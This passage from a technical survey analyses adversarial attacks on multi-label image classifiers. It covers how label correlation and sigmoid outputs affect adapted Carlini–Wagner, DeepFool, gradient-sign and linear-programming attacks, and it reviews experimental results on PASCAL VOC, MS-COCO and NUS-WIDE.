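which is always negative. Lowering any logit therefore raises every other class's probability. Suppose an attack on the photograph lowers the logit for "bicycle" from 3 to 1.5 and leaves "person" at 2 and "vehicle" at 1. The probability of "person" rises from 0.24 to 0.51, although nothing about the person has changed, and the prediction becomes "person".

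With sigmoids, the same derivative is zero. When the output for "bicycle" falls from 0.95 to 0.82, "person" stays at 0.88 and "vehicle" at 0.73, and the network still predicts all three labels.

The loss gradients differ in the same way. The usual multi-label loss is binary cross-entropy, which adds up a separate loss for each label. If $v_i$ is 1 for a label that should be present and 0 for one that should be absent, then

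$$L = -\sum_i \left[v_i \log \sigma(z_i) + (1 - v_i)\log(1 - \sigma(z_i))\right], \qquad \nabla_x L = \sum_i \left(\sigma(z_i) - v_i\right)\nabla_x z_i.$$

Any component that the logits' gradients share cancels in the multiclass version but not in the multi-label one. When all three labels are true, the weights are −0.12 for "person", −0.05 for "bicycle" and −0.27 for "vehicle", so a non-targeted attack pushes all three logits down at once. It pushes hardest on "vehicle", the label the network is least sure of.

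The labels can still affect one another through the pixels. A small step $\delta$ changes label $j$'s logit by roughly $\nabla_x z_j \cdot \delta$. If the attacker steps against label $i$'s gradient, $\delta = -\alpha \nabla_x z_i$, label $j$ moves by

$$-\alpha\, \nabla_x z_i \cdot \nabla_x z_j.$$

If the two gradients are perpendicular, label $j$'s score doesn't change. If they point in similar directions, it falls along with label $i$'s score, and if they point in opposite directions, it rises.

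The gradients of different labels' scores are often similar because most multi-label networks compute one list of features from the image and give each label its own weights on that list. If bicycles usually appear with riders in the training images, features of a rider help predict both "bicycle" and "person". The network then learns to raise and lower the two scores together, which is called label correlation.

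### Where the multiclass attacks go wrong

*TkML-AP* (2021) notes that attacks such as DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack aim only to change the top label.

The margin loss, $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$, becomes positive when another class's logit exceeds that of the true class. In a multi-label network, a positive margin loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for an error. Lowering the "bicycle" logit from 3 to 1.5 puts it below "person" and makes the margin loss positive, but the network still predicts every label. Subtracting 4 from all three logits, as in the earlier example, removes every label from the prediction but leaves the margin loss unchanged.

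Song and colleagues' version of the Carlini–Wagner attack compares each label with its threshold instead. Let $s_i$ be the sign that label $i$'s logit should have after the attack, which is $-y_i$ for labels in $A$ and $y_i$ for labels in $B$. In terms of logits, the attack minimises

$$\|\delta\| + \lambda \sum_{i \in A \cup B} \max(0,\, -s_i z_i).$$

A label contributes nothing to the gradient while it is on the correct side of its threshold. The keep set therefore has no influence at the start, and the attack begins to correct a kept label only after that label has crossed its threshold.

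Song and colleagues apply the hinge to the sigmoid outputs, with a threshold of 0.5. A sigmoid is nearly flat when the network is confident, a problem that Carlini and Wagner avoided by using logits. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at the threshold, 0.045 at a logit of 3 and 0.00005 at a logit of 10, so the attack gets very little gradient for the labels whose logits must change most.

The sum also allows partial success. An attack on 20 labels can reach its target on 19 of them, whereas a targeted multiclass attack either reaches its class or doesn't. Song and colleagues keep the perturbation that satisfies the most conditions and compare sizes only to break ties.

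The gradient sign attacks need the least adjustment. The attacker computes binary cross-entropy against the desired labels and changes the input to reduce it. But a lower total loss doesn't always mean a better attack. Suppose there are 20 labels, each with its threshold at a logit of 0. An attack that puts every logit on the desired side by 0.1 succeeds with a loss of 12.9, while one that puts 19 logits on the desired side by 5 and leaves the last on the wrong side by 0.1 fails with a loss of only 0.87.

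Besides excluding useful pixels, saliency maps can select pixels that disturb other labels, because the test for the other outputs is whether brightening a pixel lowers their *sum*. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the target, "bicycle", at a rate of 5, raises "person" at 4 and lowers "vehicle" at 4.1. The rates for the other two sum to −0.1, so the pixel passes, although it changes both of them almost as fast as the target. An attacker with a keep set would have to check each label separately.

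DeepFool's boundary-distance formula still works for the non-targeted goal, with $d_i = |z_i| / \|\nabla_x z_i\|_2$ for each label. If the three labels' gradients for the photograph have equal length, "vehicle" is the nearest label to flip, although it would be the most distant target in the multiclass version. DeepFool's stopping rule is wrong for a targeted attack, because the first label to flip may not be in the change set. Stepping to one threshold after another doesn't solve this, because a step that fixes one label can push another to the wrong side of its threshold.

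### A worked example with two labels

Consider a network with two input numbers and two labels, both present, with thresholds at 0. Label 1 scores 1 and label 2 scores 0.5. Their gradients have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, for example $(1, 0)$ and $(0.9, 0.436)$. After a perturbation $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$, the scores are

$$z_1 = 1 + \delta_1, \qquad z_2 = 0.5 + 0.9\,\delta_1 + 0.436\,\delta_2.$$

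The attacker wants to lower label 1's score to 0 while keeping label 2's score at or above 0. The valid range of pixel values plays no part here.

The shortest perturbation that brings label 1 to its threshold is $(-1, 0)$, with an $L_2$ length of 1. It also lowers label 2's score by 0.9, to −0.4, so the network no longer predicts either label.

To save label 2, the attacker can use the second input, which label 1 doesn't depend on. Label 2 needs another 0.4, and each unit of $\delta_2$ supplies 0.436, so $\delta_2$ has to be about 0.92. The perturbation $(-1, 0.92)$ leaves both labels exactly at 0, and its length is

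$$\sqrt{1^2 + 0.92^2} \approx 1.36.$$

If the attacker keeps label 2's score at exactly 0.5, the second input has to make up the full 0.9. This requires $\delta_2 \approx 2.06$ and a total length of 2.29, 69% more than just keeping the label present. An attack that holds the scores of other labels fixed, or tries to, can therefore use a larger perturbation than the attacker needs.

The table repeats the calculation for other cosine similarities.

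| Cosine similarity | Label 2 after the shortest attack on label 1 | Length needed to keep label 2 present | Length needed to hold its score at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 1.4 | 1 | 2.29 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.36 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | −0.49 | 3.61 | 7.09 |
| 1 | −0.5 | impossible | impossible |

For a cosine similarity $c$ of at least 0.5 but below 1, the length needed to keep label 2 present is

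$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{(c - 0.5)^2}{1 - c^2}}.$$

When the cosine similarity between the two labels' gradients is below 0.5, keeping label 2 requires no extra perturbation, because the attack on label 1 doesn't push label 2's score as far as its threshold. Above 0.5, the extra perturbation grows slowly at first and then very steeply. From 0.9 to 0.99, the attack on label 1 alone shifts label 2's score only slightly more, but an attack that also keeps label 2 needs more than twice the perturbation. This is because the attacker can protect label 2 only through the part of its gradient that is orthogonal to label 1's, and that part shrinks from 0.436 to 0.141.

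Label correlation can also help the attacker. When the cosine between the two labels' gradients is 0.9, a perturbation of length 1 removes both labels, because lowering label 1's score also lowers label 2's. With perpendicular gradients, removing both would take a length of 1.12. Correlation means that a smaller perturbation can move the labels together, as they moved in training, but a larger one is needed to separate them.

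Suppose the attacker in this example adds a loss for changing label 1 to a loss for keeping label 2. With binary cross-entropy, the first descent step moves the input along $-0.73\,\nabla z_1 + 0.38\,\nabla z_2$. Because the two gradients point partly in the same direction, the second term cancels 46% of the first term's effect on label 1, and label 2's score still falls. Mahmood and Elhamifar measured such conflicts in real networks and devised a projection method to reduce them.

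### Solving for all the labels at once

Song and colleagues' version of DeepFool deals with all the labels in each step. It replaces every logit with its linear approximation, which turns the goal into a list of linear conditions,

$$s_i\left(z_i + \nabla_x z_i \cdot \delta\right) \geq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \in A \cup B,$$

and then looks for a short $\delta$ that satisfies them. (They write the conditions with the sigmoid outputs and a threshold of 0.5, but the idea is the same.)

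Finding the shortest $\delta$ under inequalities takes an iterative solver. A shortcut is to treat the conditions as equations and solve them with a pseudo-inverse, which gives the shortest perturbation that puts every label in $A$ and $B$ exactly on its threshold. This is roughly what the attacker wants for the labels in $A$, but forcing the labels in $B$ onto their thresholds can make the perturbation much longer than necessary.

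In the worked example, requiring label 2 to end at 0 does no harm, because the best solution puts it there anyway. But suppose label 2 starts with a score of 3 instead of 0.5. The simple attack on label 1 now leaves label 2 at 2.1, well above its threshold, so a perturbation of length 1 is enough. The equations still require label 2 to fall to 0. That takes a perturbation of $(-1, -4.82)$, which is nearly five times as long and needlessly brings label 2 down to its threshold.

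Song and colleagues attribute this attack's large perturbations to the difficulty of satisfying several linear conditions together. The attack's use of equations is probably a large part of the reason, since the keep set contains 18 of the 20 labels in their main targeted test.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Multi-label Adversarial Examples by Linear Programming*, keep the inequalities as constraints, minimising the $L_\infty$ norm of the perturbation subject to a linear limit on each label's loss. This norm is a maximum, which a linear program can't contain directly, so they add one variable, require every pixel change to lie between plus and minus that variable, and minimise it. For a colour image of 448 by 448 pixels, the program has about 600,000 unknowns, and setting it up requires computing every label's gradient.

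The choice of norm can change how much larger a perturbation must be to preserve another label. In the worked example, the perturbation $(-1, 0.92)$ preserves label 2 and has an $L_\infty$ norm of 1, the same as the attack on label 1 alone. That attack leaves the second input unchanged, but an $L_\infty$ limit allows it to change by as much as the first. Real gradients rarely contain exact zeros, but many pixels have little effect on the label under attack, and the attacker can use those pixels to preserve the other labels.

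### When no perturbation satisfies every condition

If the labels' gradients are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the linear conditions always have a solution, so the attacker can set every score to any value. The gradients are normally independent because an image has far more pixels than most networks have labels.

There may be no solution when the gradients are linearly dependent. In the last row of the earlier table, the two gradients are identical, so lowering label 1's score by 1 also lowers label 2's score by 1. Identical gradients don't always rule out an attack. If label 2's score had started at 1.5, it would have ended at 0.5, and the label would still have been predicted.

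The general test comes from Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. The conditions have no solution exactly when there are weights $\mu_i \geq 0$ such that

$$\sum_i \mu_i s_i \nabla_x z_i = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i \mu_i s_i z_i < 0.$$

The first equation gives a combination of scores that no perturbation can change. The inequality means that this combination is negative before the attack, but it would have to be zero or positive for all the conditions to hold. With identical gradients and weights of 1, the combination is $z_2 - z_1$. It is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$ in the example, so the attack is impossible, and $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$ in the variant, so the attack works.

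A network with fewer features than labels cannot output some combinations of labels, however large the perturbation. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (Grivas, Vergari and Lopez, 2023) studies such networks. Each label's threshold is a flat boundary through the space of features, and these boundaries cut the space into regions, one for each combination the network can output. Three lines through the origin of a plane make only six regions, so a network with two features and three labels cannot output two of the eight combinations. Giving each label an adjustable offset raises the number of regions to seven.

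For $n$ labels and $d$ features without offsets, and barring coincidences in the weights, the number of possible combinations is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{n-1}{k}.$$

With 1,000 labels and 500 features, a network can output at most half of all label combinations, and the share drops quickly with fewer features. The missing combinations can include ones people need. Grivas and colleagues trained a network with 50 features to assign 8,921 medical codes to hospital records, and found a set of seven codes in the data that the network could not output for any record.

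This limit has no close counterpart in multiclass networks, where a class can be impossible to predict but, according to Grivas and colleagues, rarely is in practice. It doesn't affect a typical PASCAL VOC network, which has 20 labels and many more features. It could affect the 9,600-label network that Mahmood and Elhamifar attacked, which would need about 9,600 features to make every combination possible. Even with enough features, a combination that is possible for some list of feature values may not be possible for any image, because not every list comes from an image.

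In most experiments, the budget is a more immediate obstacle. With an $L_2$ budget of 1.2, the attacker in the worked example can remove label 1 with a perturbation of length 1, and can keep label 2 by leaving the input unchanged. Removing label 1 while keeping label 2 requires a length of 1.36, which exceeds the budget. The limits on pixel values have the same effect.

Mahmood and Elhamifar suggest that the linear-programming attack failed on many images because complex relations among the labels left the program without a solution. Related labels alone usually still leave a solution, even at a cosine similarity of 0.99. But that solution is a large perturbation, and their experiments allowed each pixel to change by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Related labels and a tight budget together are therefore a likelier explanation than either alone.

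A long solution is also less reliable, because the linear approximation holds only near the original image. A perturbation that has to be 3.6 times as long may satisfy all the linear conditions and still fail on the network. It is also possible for a perturbation that violates some of those conditions to succeed, because the gradients change along the way and may become less similar.

### Separately trained classifiers

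Much of the difficulty described so far comes from shared features, which not every multi-label classifier has. The oldest approach, binary relevance, trains a separate two-class classifier for each label. Song and colleagues left such classifiers out of their experiments, arguing that each one is an ordinary classifier that ordinary attacks can easily fool.

An attacker who wants to flip one label, such as "bicycle", and doesn't care whether the others change can run any of the standard attacks without modification, even if the labels share features in the network.

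The argument is weaker for attacks on several labels, because all the classifiers receive the same image. Suppose one classifier errs only if a particular input value rises by 1, and another errs only if that value falls by 1. Each is easy to fool alone, but no single image fools both. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) states the general result that, for any perturbation budget, there are cases where no perturbation fools every classifier. Its attack follows the gradient of a weighted sum of the classifiers' losses, and is proven to find the best perturbation if there is one that fools them all.

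Training the classifiers separately may still make the problem easier by making their gradients less alike. If the gradients are perpendicular, flipping one label doesn't disturb the others, and the squared lengths of the perturbations add up. Flipping 20 labels that each need a perturbation of length 1 then takes a combined perturbation of length $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$. But classifiers trained on the same photographs can learn the same associations, such as riders with bicycles, so separate training doesn't guarantee perpendicular gradients.

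Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, derive a similar result for networks that perform several tasks at once, such as recognising objects and estimating their distance. They measure vulnerability by how fast an attack can raise the average loss over $M$ tasks. If the tasks' loss gradients are independent and of similar size, they partly cancel in the average, and vulnerability falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. If every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, their formula becomes

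$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (M-1)\rho}{M}}.$$

For 20 tasks, this is 0.22 with no correlation and 0.95 with a correlation of 0.9, compared with 1 for a single task. So 20 strongly correlated labels together are hardly more robust than one label if the attacker wants to increase every loss.

Mao and colleagues conclude that networks with more outputs are more robust, but whether this holds depends on the attacker's goal. The average loss is a reasonable measure if the attacker wants to spoil every output. If the attacker needs only one wrong label, each additional output gives them another chance to succeed.

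In *PatchDEMUX*, Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025) measure the difference between fooling a network on each label separately and fooling it on all of them with one image. Their defence is against attackers who can change everything inside a small patch of the image, here about 2% of its area. It treats a multi-label network as a set of separate two-class classifiers and works out which labels no patch could change. Assuming that one patch could change all the other labels at once is safe but too pessimistic. In their example, a patch in the bottom left corner could hide a dog and a bicycle, but hiding the people would take a patch near the top. One patch can't be in both places, so the network must still detect at least one of the three.

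Taking this into account raised the guaranteed average precision on the MS-COCO photographs from 41.8% to 44.9%. Average precision combines how many of the reported labels are right with how many of the true labels the network finds. The small gain suggests that the labels were often vulnerable to a patch in the same place. Both figures are guaranteed minimums, so they don't measure how well a real attack would do.

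## Experiments that carry multiclass attacks over to multi-label networks

Multiclass attacks can work well on multi-label networks if the attacker gives each label its own loss term and takes many steps. In one test, an adapted Carlini–Wagner attack made a network report all 81 of its labels at once on 99% of the images. Adapted versions of DeepFool and the one-step attacks often fail at much easier goals, and the number of labels is only part of the reason.

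### The adapted attacks

Song and colleagues rebuilt the fast gradient sign method, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool for a change set $A$ and a keep set $B$. Their sign method takes one step that lowers the total of the labels' sigmoid losses $\ell$:

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\text{sign}\Big(\nabla_x \sum_{i \in A \cup B} \ell(s_i, z_i)\Big).$$

As before, $s_i$ is the sign that label $i$'s logit should have after the attack. A second one-step version uses the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed $L_2$ length.

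In their Carlini–Wagner attack, the constant $\lambda$ weights the sum of hinges against the size of the perturbation and starts at 100,000. The attack runs for ten rounds of up to 1,000 gradient steps each. After each round, it multiplies $\lambda$ by ten or halves it, depending on whether the round succeeded.

The pseudo-inverse step in their version of DeepFool is

$$\Delta\delta = G\,(G^\top G)^{-1} q.$$

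The columns of $G$ are the input gradients of the labels' outputs, and $q$ lists the change each output needs to reach its threshold. The attack then recomputes the gradients and repeats, up to 20 times.

This step can be far too long, because Song and colleagues apply it to the sigmoid outputs instead of the logits. Suppose a label has logit $z$. Following the tangent of the sigmoid curve down to an output of 0.5 moves the logit by

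$$\frac{\sigma(z) - 0.5}{\sigma'(z)} = \sinh z,$$

although a move of $z$ would be enough. For a logit of 1 the two are close (1.2 and 1), but for a logit of 3 the step is 10, and for a logit of 5 it is 74. If the logits were exactly linear, a label that started at 5 would land at −69, and the next step would throw it back much further in the other direction. Only labels with outputs between about 0.1 and 0.9 would ever settle at the threshold, and a confident network has few of those. Applying the same step to the logits would avoid the problem.

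Song and colleagues warn that the procedure may not converge, and a later test by van Thiel, in *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*, suggests that it often doesn't. Van Thiel tried to flip all 80 labels of Query2Label, a transformer trained on the MS-COCO photographs. The DeepFool version flipped 8.6 labels on average, even though its largest pixel change averaged 0.99, almost the whole range from black to white.

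Song and colleagues also designed two attacks for networks that rank labels and have no fixed thresholds. Let $N$ be the labels that should end up absent and $P$ those that should end up present. If every label is in the change set or the keep set, the first attack, Rank I, minimises

$$\|\delta\| + \lambda \max\Big(0,\ \max_{i \in N} e^{f_i} - \min_{j \in P} e^{f_j}\Big),$$

where $f_i$ is the network's output for label $i$. The loss reaches zero once every label in $P$ outranks every label in $N$. If the attacker ignores some labels, the loss places them between the two groups.

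Rank I can stop before changing the image. For example, an attacker might want to remove the second of three labels whose outputs are 0.01, 0.98 and 0.99. The third label, which should stay, already outranks the other two, so the loss is zero for the unaltered image. Rank II also requires newly removed labels to rank below those that were absent all along, so the second label must fall below the first. It likewise requires newly added labels to rank above those that were already present.

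### Flipping two labels and flipping twenty

Song and colleagues replaced the softmax layer of Inception v3 with sigmoids and retrained the network on PASCAL VOC. They attacked only images on which the network got every label right. In one test, the attacker had to remove one randomly chosen label, add another and leave the remaining 18 unchanged. In the other, the attacker had to flip all 20. Each test used 1,000 images.

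The table shows the percentage of labels in the change set that each attack failed to flip, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The last column gives the root-mean-square pixel change on the 0–255 scale for the two-label test on VOC 2007.

| Attack | 2 labels, VOC 2007 | 2 labels, VOC 2012 | 20 labels, VOC 2007 | 20 labels, VOC 2012 | Pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 90.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 5.9 |
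| One $L_2$ step | 91.0 | 89.0 | 94.4 | 94.6 | 5.9 |
| DeepFool | 71.5 | 87.5 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 11.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 5.0 | 1.7 | 55.1 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Rank I | 19.0 | 20.1 | 84.5 | 89.7 | 3.2 |
| Rank II | 0.0 | 0.9 | 87.6 | 90.3 | 5.2 |

When the attacks had to flip two labels, the Carlini–Wagner attack failed on few of them and needed the smallest perturbation. Rank II failed on even fewer, but its perturbation was about twice as large. The one-step attacks changed the image more than the Carlini–Wagner attack but left about nine in ten labels unchanged.

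Every attack changed fewer than 5% of the labels in the keep set. This is not evidence that the weak attacks work, because the unaltered image already meets 18 of the 20 conditions.

In the test on all 20 labels, the Carlini–Wagner attack left 55% of the labels unflipped on VOC 2007 but only 5% on VOC 2012. Song and colleagues don't explain the gap, which is puzzling because the datasets have the same labels, the two networks were about equally accurate, and the perturbations were of similar size (9.2 and 10.0). A misprint in one cell is unlikely, because the other measures differ in the same direction. For example, the attack left 14% of label pairs in the wrong order on VOC 2007 and 1% on VOC 2012.

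The ranking attacks also failed to flip most of the 20 labels, but they almost completely reversed the labels' order. On VOC 2007, only about 7% of the pairs had not been reversed, after pixel changes of 3.9 for Rank I and 6.3 for Rank II. So a system that acts on the highest-ranked labels would have failed badly, while one that applies a threshold of 0.5 would have changed few of its answers.

Song and colleagues then tried removing "person" from 100 images and adding "sheep" to another 100, keeping the other 19 labels unchanged. The Carlini–Wagner attack failed on 7% of the images for "person" and 8% for "sheep", with pixel changes of 1.6 and 1.9. It left most outputs close to 0.5, because the hinge loss is flat once a label has crossed its threshold. Rank I failed to remove "person" from 98% of the images because it stopped early, as described above, after almost imperceptible changes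 averaging 0.14. Rank II always removed "person" but failed to add "sheep" on 15% of the images, because it only has to make "sheep" the top-ranked label, and in an image with few labels the top-ranked one can still score below 0.5.

Saving the altered images as JPEG files moved the outputs much of the way back to their original values. Song and colleagues suggest JPEG compression as a simple defence, although they note that it doesn't always work against larger perturbations. They also didn't design their attacks to survive compression. Athalye and colleagues defeated JPEG compression in multiclass networks with attacks designed to account for it.

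### The linear-programming attack

The linear-programming attack of Zhou and colleagues gives each label some leeway instead of forcing it onto its threshold. If $L_i$ is label $i$'s loss with respect to the desired answer, the perturbation must satisfy

$$\nabla_x L_i \cdot \delta \;\leq\; L_i(\text{at the threshold}) - L_i(\text{now}).$$

The right-hand side is negative for a label that must change and positive for one that is already correct. Suppose the attacker wants to remove "bicycle", with a logit of 3, and keep "person", with a logit of 2. Binary cross-entropy gives a loss of 0.69 at the threshold. The loss for "bicycle" is currently 3.05, so it must fall by at least 2.36. The loss for "person" is 0.13, so it may rise by up to 0.57.

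These limits are wrong for both labels because they rely on a linear approximation of the loss. For "bicycle", the program requires a drop of only 2.47 in the logit, which leaves it at 0.53, so the network still predicts a bicycle. For "person", it allows a drop of 4.75, although a drop of 2 is enough to lose the label. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logit, so one step always errs in these two directions if the logits are linear. Repeating the step from the new point can correct both errors.

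Zhou and colleagues report success rates competitive with those of earlier multi-label attacks and significantly smaller perturbations. Van Thiel's test supports the claim about perturbation size more than the one about success rates. On Query2Label, the largest pixel change made by their linear-programming attack averaged 0.044, but the attack flipped only 12 of the 80 labels. At the same budget, an ordinary iterative attack with momentum and binary cross-entropy flipped 46.5. The linear program's perturbations were therefore small partly because it failed to flip labels that the same budget could have flipped.

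The Carlini–Wagner attack flipped 76.6 labels in this test, but its largest pixel change averaged 0.32. With pixel changes limited to 0.32, the momentum attack flipped 73.2 labels, so larger perturbations account for much of the Carlini–Wagner attack's lead over the other adapted attacks.

### Hiding labels and adding them

*Comprehensive Comparisons of Gradient-Based Multi-label Adversarial Attacks* (Zhijian Chen, Wenjian Luo and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of these methods. It covers nine attacks, five of them newly adapted from multiclass networks, and six types of goal. Most multi-step attacks beat the one-step attacks. Adding labels was harder than hiding them, and the adversarial examples transferred only weakly to other multi-label networks.

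Removing information from an image tends to hide labels, which may be why hiding labels is easier than adding them. Chen and colleagues use this effect in a later attack, which can start from an image so blurred that the network no longer outputs any label. No similarly crude change makes a network output a chosen label, such as "sheep".

The results for "person" and "sheep" seem to show the same asymmetry, but they also reflect how common the two labels are. Song and colleagues chose to remove "person", the most frequent label in the dataset, and to add "sheep", the least frequent. Van Thiel found that labels common in the training images get higher scores even when they are absent from a photograph. On three of the four networks in this analysis, absent labels with higher scores were also easier to add, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.76. "Sheep" was therefore probably among the hardest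 labels to add.

*Hiding All Labels for Multi-label Images* (Zhou, Luo and others, 2021) introduced the goal of making a network output no labels. In *Showing Many Labels*, Liu and colleagues try to make a network output every label it can. They count how often an attack reaches a given number of labels, starting from images with 1.2 to 1.6 labels on average.

The experiments tested two networks. ML-LIW was built for the experiments as a copy of Song and colleagues' Inception v3, and ML-GCN uses a graph of which labels occur together. The table shows success rates in per cent. NUS-WIDE is a collection of web photographs with 81 labels.

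| Attack | ML-GCN, VOC 2007, at least 3 labels | ML-GCN, VOC 2007, all 20 | ML-GCN, NUS-WIDE, all 81 | ML-LIW, VOC 2007, at least 9 | ML-LIW, VOC 2007, all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One $L_2$ step | 13.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Many sign steps | 100 | 98.9 | 0 | 30.3 | 0 |
| PGD | 100 | 100 | 0 | 29.9 | 0 |
| PGD with sparse steps | 100 | 92.4 | 0 | 4.3 | 0 |
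| Many steps with momentum | 100 | 100 | 83.2 | 92.0 | 1.4 |
| DeepFool | 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 100 | 44.8 |
| Linear programming | 22.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original photographs rarely show more than a few kinds of object, so a prediction of all 20 labels, let alone 81, is absurd. ML-GCN represents which labels belong together, but the attacks still produced such predictions.

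The ranking of the attacks is less certain than it looks in the table, because some attacks could change the image more than others. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, PGD took 40 steps of 0.002, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.08. The momentum attack took 40 steps of 0.01, so it could change a pixel by up to 0.4. Its success on all 81 labels, where PGD had none, may come from the larger steps rather than from momentum. Liu and colleagues' tables give success rates without perturbation sizes, so they don't show which was responsible.

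Even the weak attacks did better on some networks. One sign step made ML-LIW output at least nine labels on 47.4% of the COCO images, and DeepFool did so on 97.6%. (Liu and colleagues give the first figure for NUS-WIDE in their text but for COCO in their table.) ML-LIW was a poor classifier even before the attacks. Its micro-F1 score, which combines the share of output labels that are correct with the share of true labels that are found, was 0.44 on COCO, compared with 0.78 for ML-GCN.

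On the same network, the Carlini–Wagner attack made the network output at least 65 labels for 100% of the images, and the momentum attack did so for 99.6%. No attack made it output all 80 labels for any image. Similarly, on NUS-WIDE, the Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate fell from 100% at 65 labels to zero at 81. These networks probably have one or more labels that they almost never output for any image, since at least an occasional success would be expected if the last few labels were merely harder to add.

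Liu and colleagues' results also bear on the gap between VOC 2007 and VOC 2012. On their copies of Song and colleagues' network, the momentum attack made the network predict all 20 labels for 1.4% of the VOC 2007 images and 97.3% of the VOC 2012 images. The attack that takes many sign steps succeeded on none of the VOC 2007 images and 52.6% of the VOC 2012 images. The network trained on VOC 2007 may therefore be harder to push into extreme predictions. But the Carlini–Wagner attack, which produced the original gap, did about equally well on both datasets (44.8% and 42.2%), and ML-GCN showed no such difference, so the cause remains unclear.

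### A single step or too many labels

Song and colleagues attribute the failure of the one-step attacks to their poor ability to accommodate several labels. Yet one-step attacks also fail to produce a chosen class in multiclass networks, where the attacker has only one target. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, a single sign step produced a randomly chosen ImageNet target class 2% of the time. The attacks could therefore have failed to flip two labels on PASCAL VOC even without any conflict between the labels.

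Liu and colleagues' tests separate the two causes better, because the one-step and multi-step sign attacks used the same kind of loss on the same networks. On ML-GCN with VOC 2007, the multi-step attack always produced at least three labels, while the one-step attack never did. The one-step attack had the larger budget, 0.3 compared with at most 0.08, so a lack of budget can't explain its failure.

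The sign-step attack probably moved too far in a direction that was right only near the original image. A sign step of 0.3 on an image of this size can have an $L_2$ length of about 230, whereas the other one-step attack used a perturbation of length 1. The shorter step produced at least two labels on 48.1% of the images, while the sign step did so on 0.9%. A one-step attack with a better step size might have done much better than either.

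The number of labels matters too, even for attacks that take many steps. On VOC 2007, PGD made ML-LIW predict at least two labels on 98.0% of the images, at least five on 85.8%, at least nine on 29.9% and at least 17 on none. PGD targeted all 20 labels every time, and only the threshold for success changed. An attack aimed at nine chosen labels might have reached nine more often.

Van Thiel tested this idea by measuring how many labels an attack could flip within a fixed $L_\infty$ budget. The baseline was the momentum attack aimed at every label at once. In one example, it left 14 of the 80 labels with outputs between 0.4 and 0.5, having used part of its budget on each of the 14 without flipping any of them.

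One remedy is to aim only at the labels closest to their thresholds. On a convolutional network trained on MS-COCO, with a budget of 0.001, this raised the average number of flips from 4.3 to 10.0. Aiming at the same number of randomly chosen labels gave only 4.5. The attack therefore wasted its budget mainly because some targets were hard to flip, rather than because it had too many targets. In van Thiel's tests, the number of labels that flipped was about 60% of the best number of targets.

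A second remedy keeps all the labels as targets but changes the loss. Suppose the attacker wants to add two absent labels, one with a logit of −0.4 and one with a logit of −5. Binary cross-entropy gives their gradients weights of 0.60 and 0.99, so the attack pushes harder on the second label, which is further from flipping. A loss that is linear in the sigmoid output gives them weights of 0.24 and 0.007, so the first label gets 36 times the weight of the second. Because the sigmoid is flat far from zero, this loss helps an attacker who wants to flip as many labels as possible but hinders one who must flip every target. Van Thiel's loss combines the two and gives cross-entropy more weight as the perturbation budget grows.

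The largest gains, at a budget of 0.001, have little practical value. That budget is about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale, so rounding the image to whole pixel values would erase the perturbation. At 0.006, aiming at the nearest labels raised the number of flips only from 41.7 to 44.1. Gains at usable budgets were larger on a more robust network, Query2Label trained on NUS-WIDE, where the mixed loss raised the number of flips from 7.1 to 11.5 at a budget of 0.011, or almost three steps.

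Van Thiel also tried choosing target labels whose scores tend to rise and fall together. This clearly helped on only one network, Query2Label trained on MS-COCO, where it raised the number of flips from 30.9 to 33.7 at a budget of 0.024. However, the attacker in this test wants as many flips as possible and has no keep set, so the test leaves out the case where label correlation causes the most trouble.

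In van Thiel's tests, an attack sometimes flipped fewer labels when given a larger budget. On Query2Label, the momentum attack flipped 73.2 labels when its budget matched the Carlini–Wagner attack's 0.32, but only 40.8 when it matched DeepFool's 0.99. A larger budget should never reduce the number of labels an attacker can flip, and 0.99 is enough to replace nearly the whole image, so the search must have failed. Even a multi-step attack can therefore understate how many labels an attacker could flip.

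### Attacks without gradients

Researchers have also carried over attacks that only query the network. *A comprehensive transplanting of black-box adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that they worked for every type of goal except flipping all the labels. Most hid every label on more than 60% of the images for ML-GCN and more than 30% for ML-LIW. *Multilabel Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Only With Predicted Labels* introduced two attacks that use only the network's predicted labels, not its scores. Chen and colleagues later presented a stronger attack, which blurs the object to be hidden and then undoes as much of the change as it can. Within 10,000 queries, it hid one label and kept all the others on 66% to 91% of the images, depending on the network and dataset, compared with 14% to 51% for the two earlier attacks. Each figure comes from only 100 images, and the attacker must first train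 an object detector that recognizes the same labels as the network.

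## Experiments with targeted attacks that use the relations among labels

The adapted multiclass attacks treat each label as a separate condition, even though the scores for correlated labels, such as "bicycle" and "person", are linked. Some labels are also related by meaning, since every bicycle is a vehicle. Ma, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Multi-Label Adversarial Attack Based on Label Correlation* that attacks which neglect label correlation use larger perturbations than they need.

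### Two losses in conflict

Mahmood and Elhamifar start from two simple attacks. The first lowers only $L_A$, the binary cross-entropy on the change set, computed against the labels the attacker wants. The second lowers $L_A + L_B$, where $L_B$ is the same loss on all the other labels, computed against their original values.

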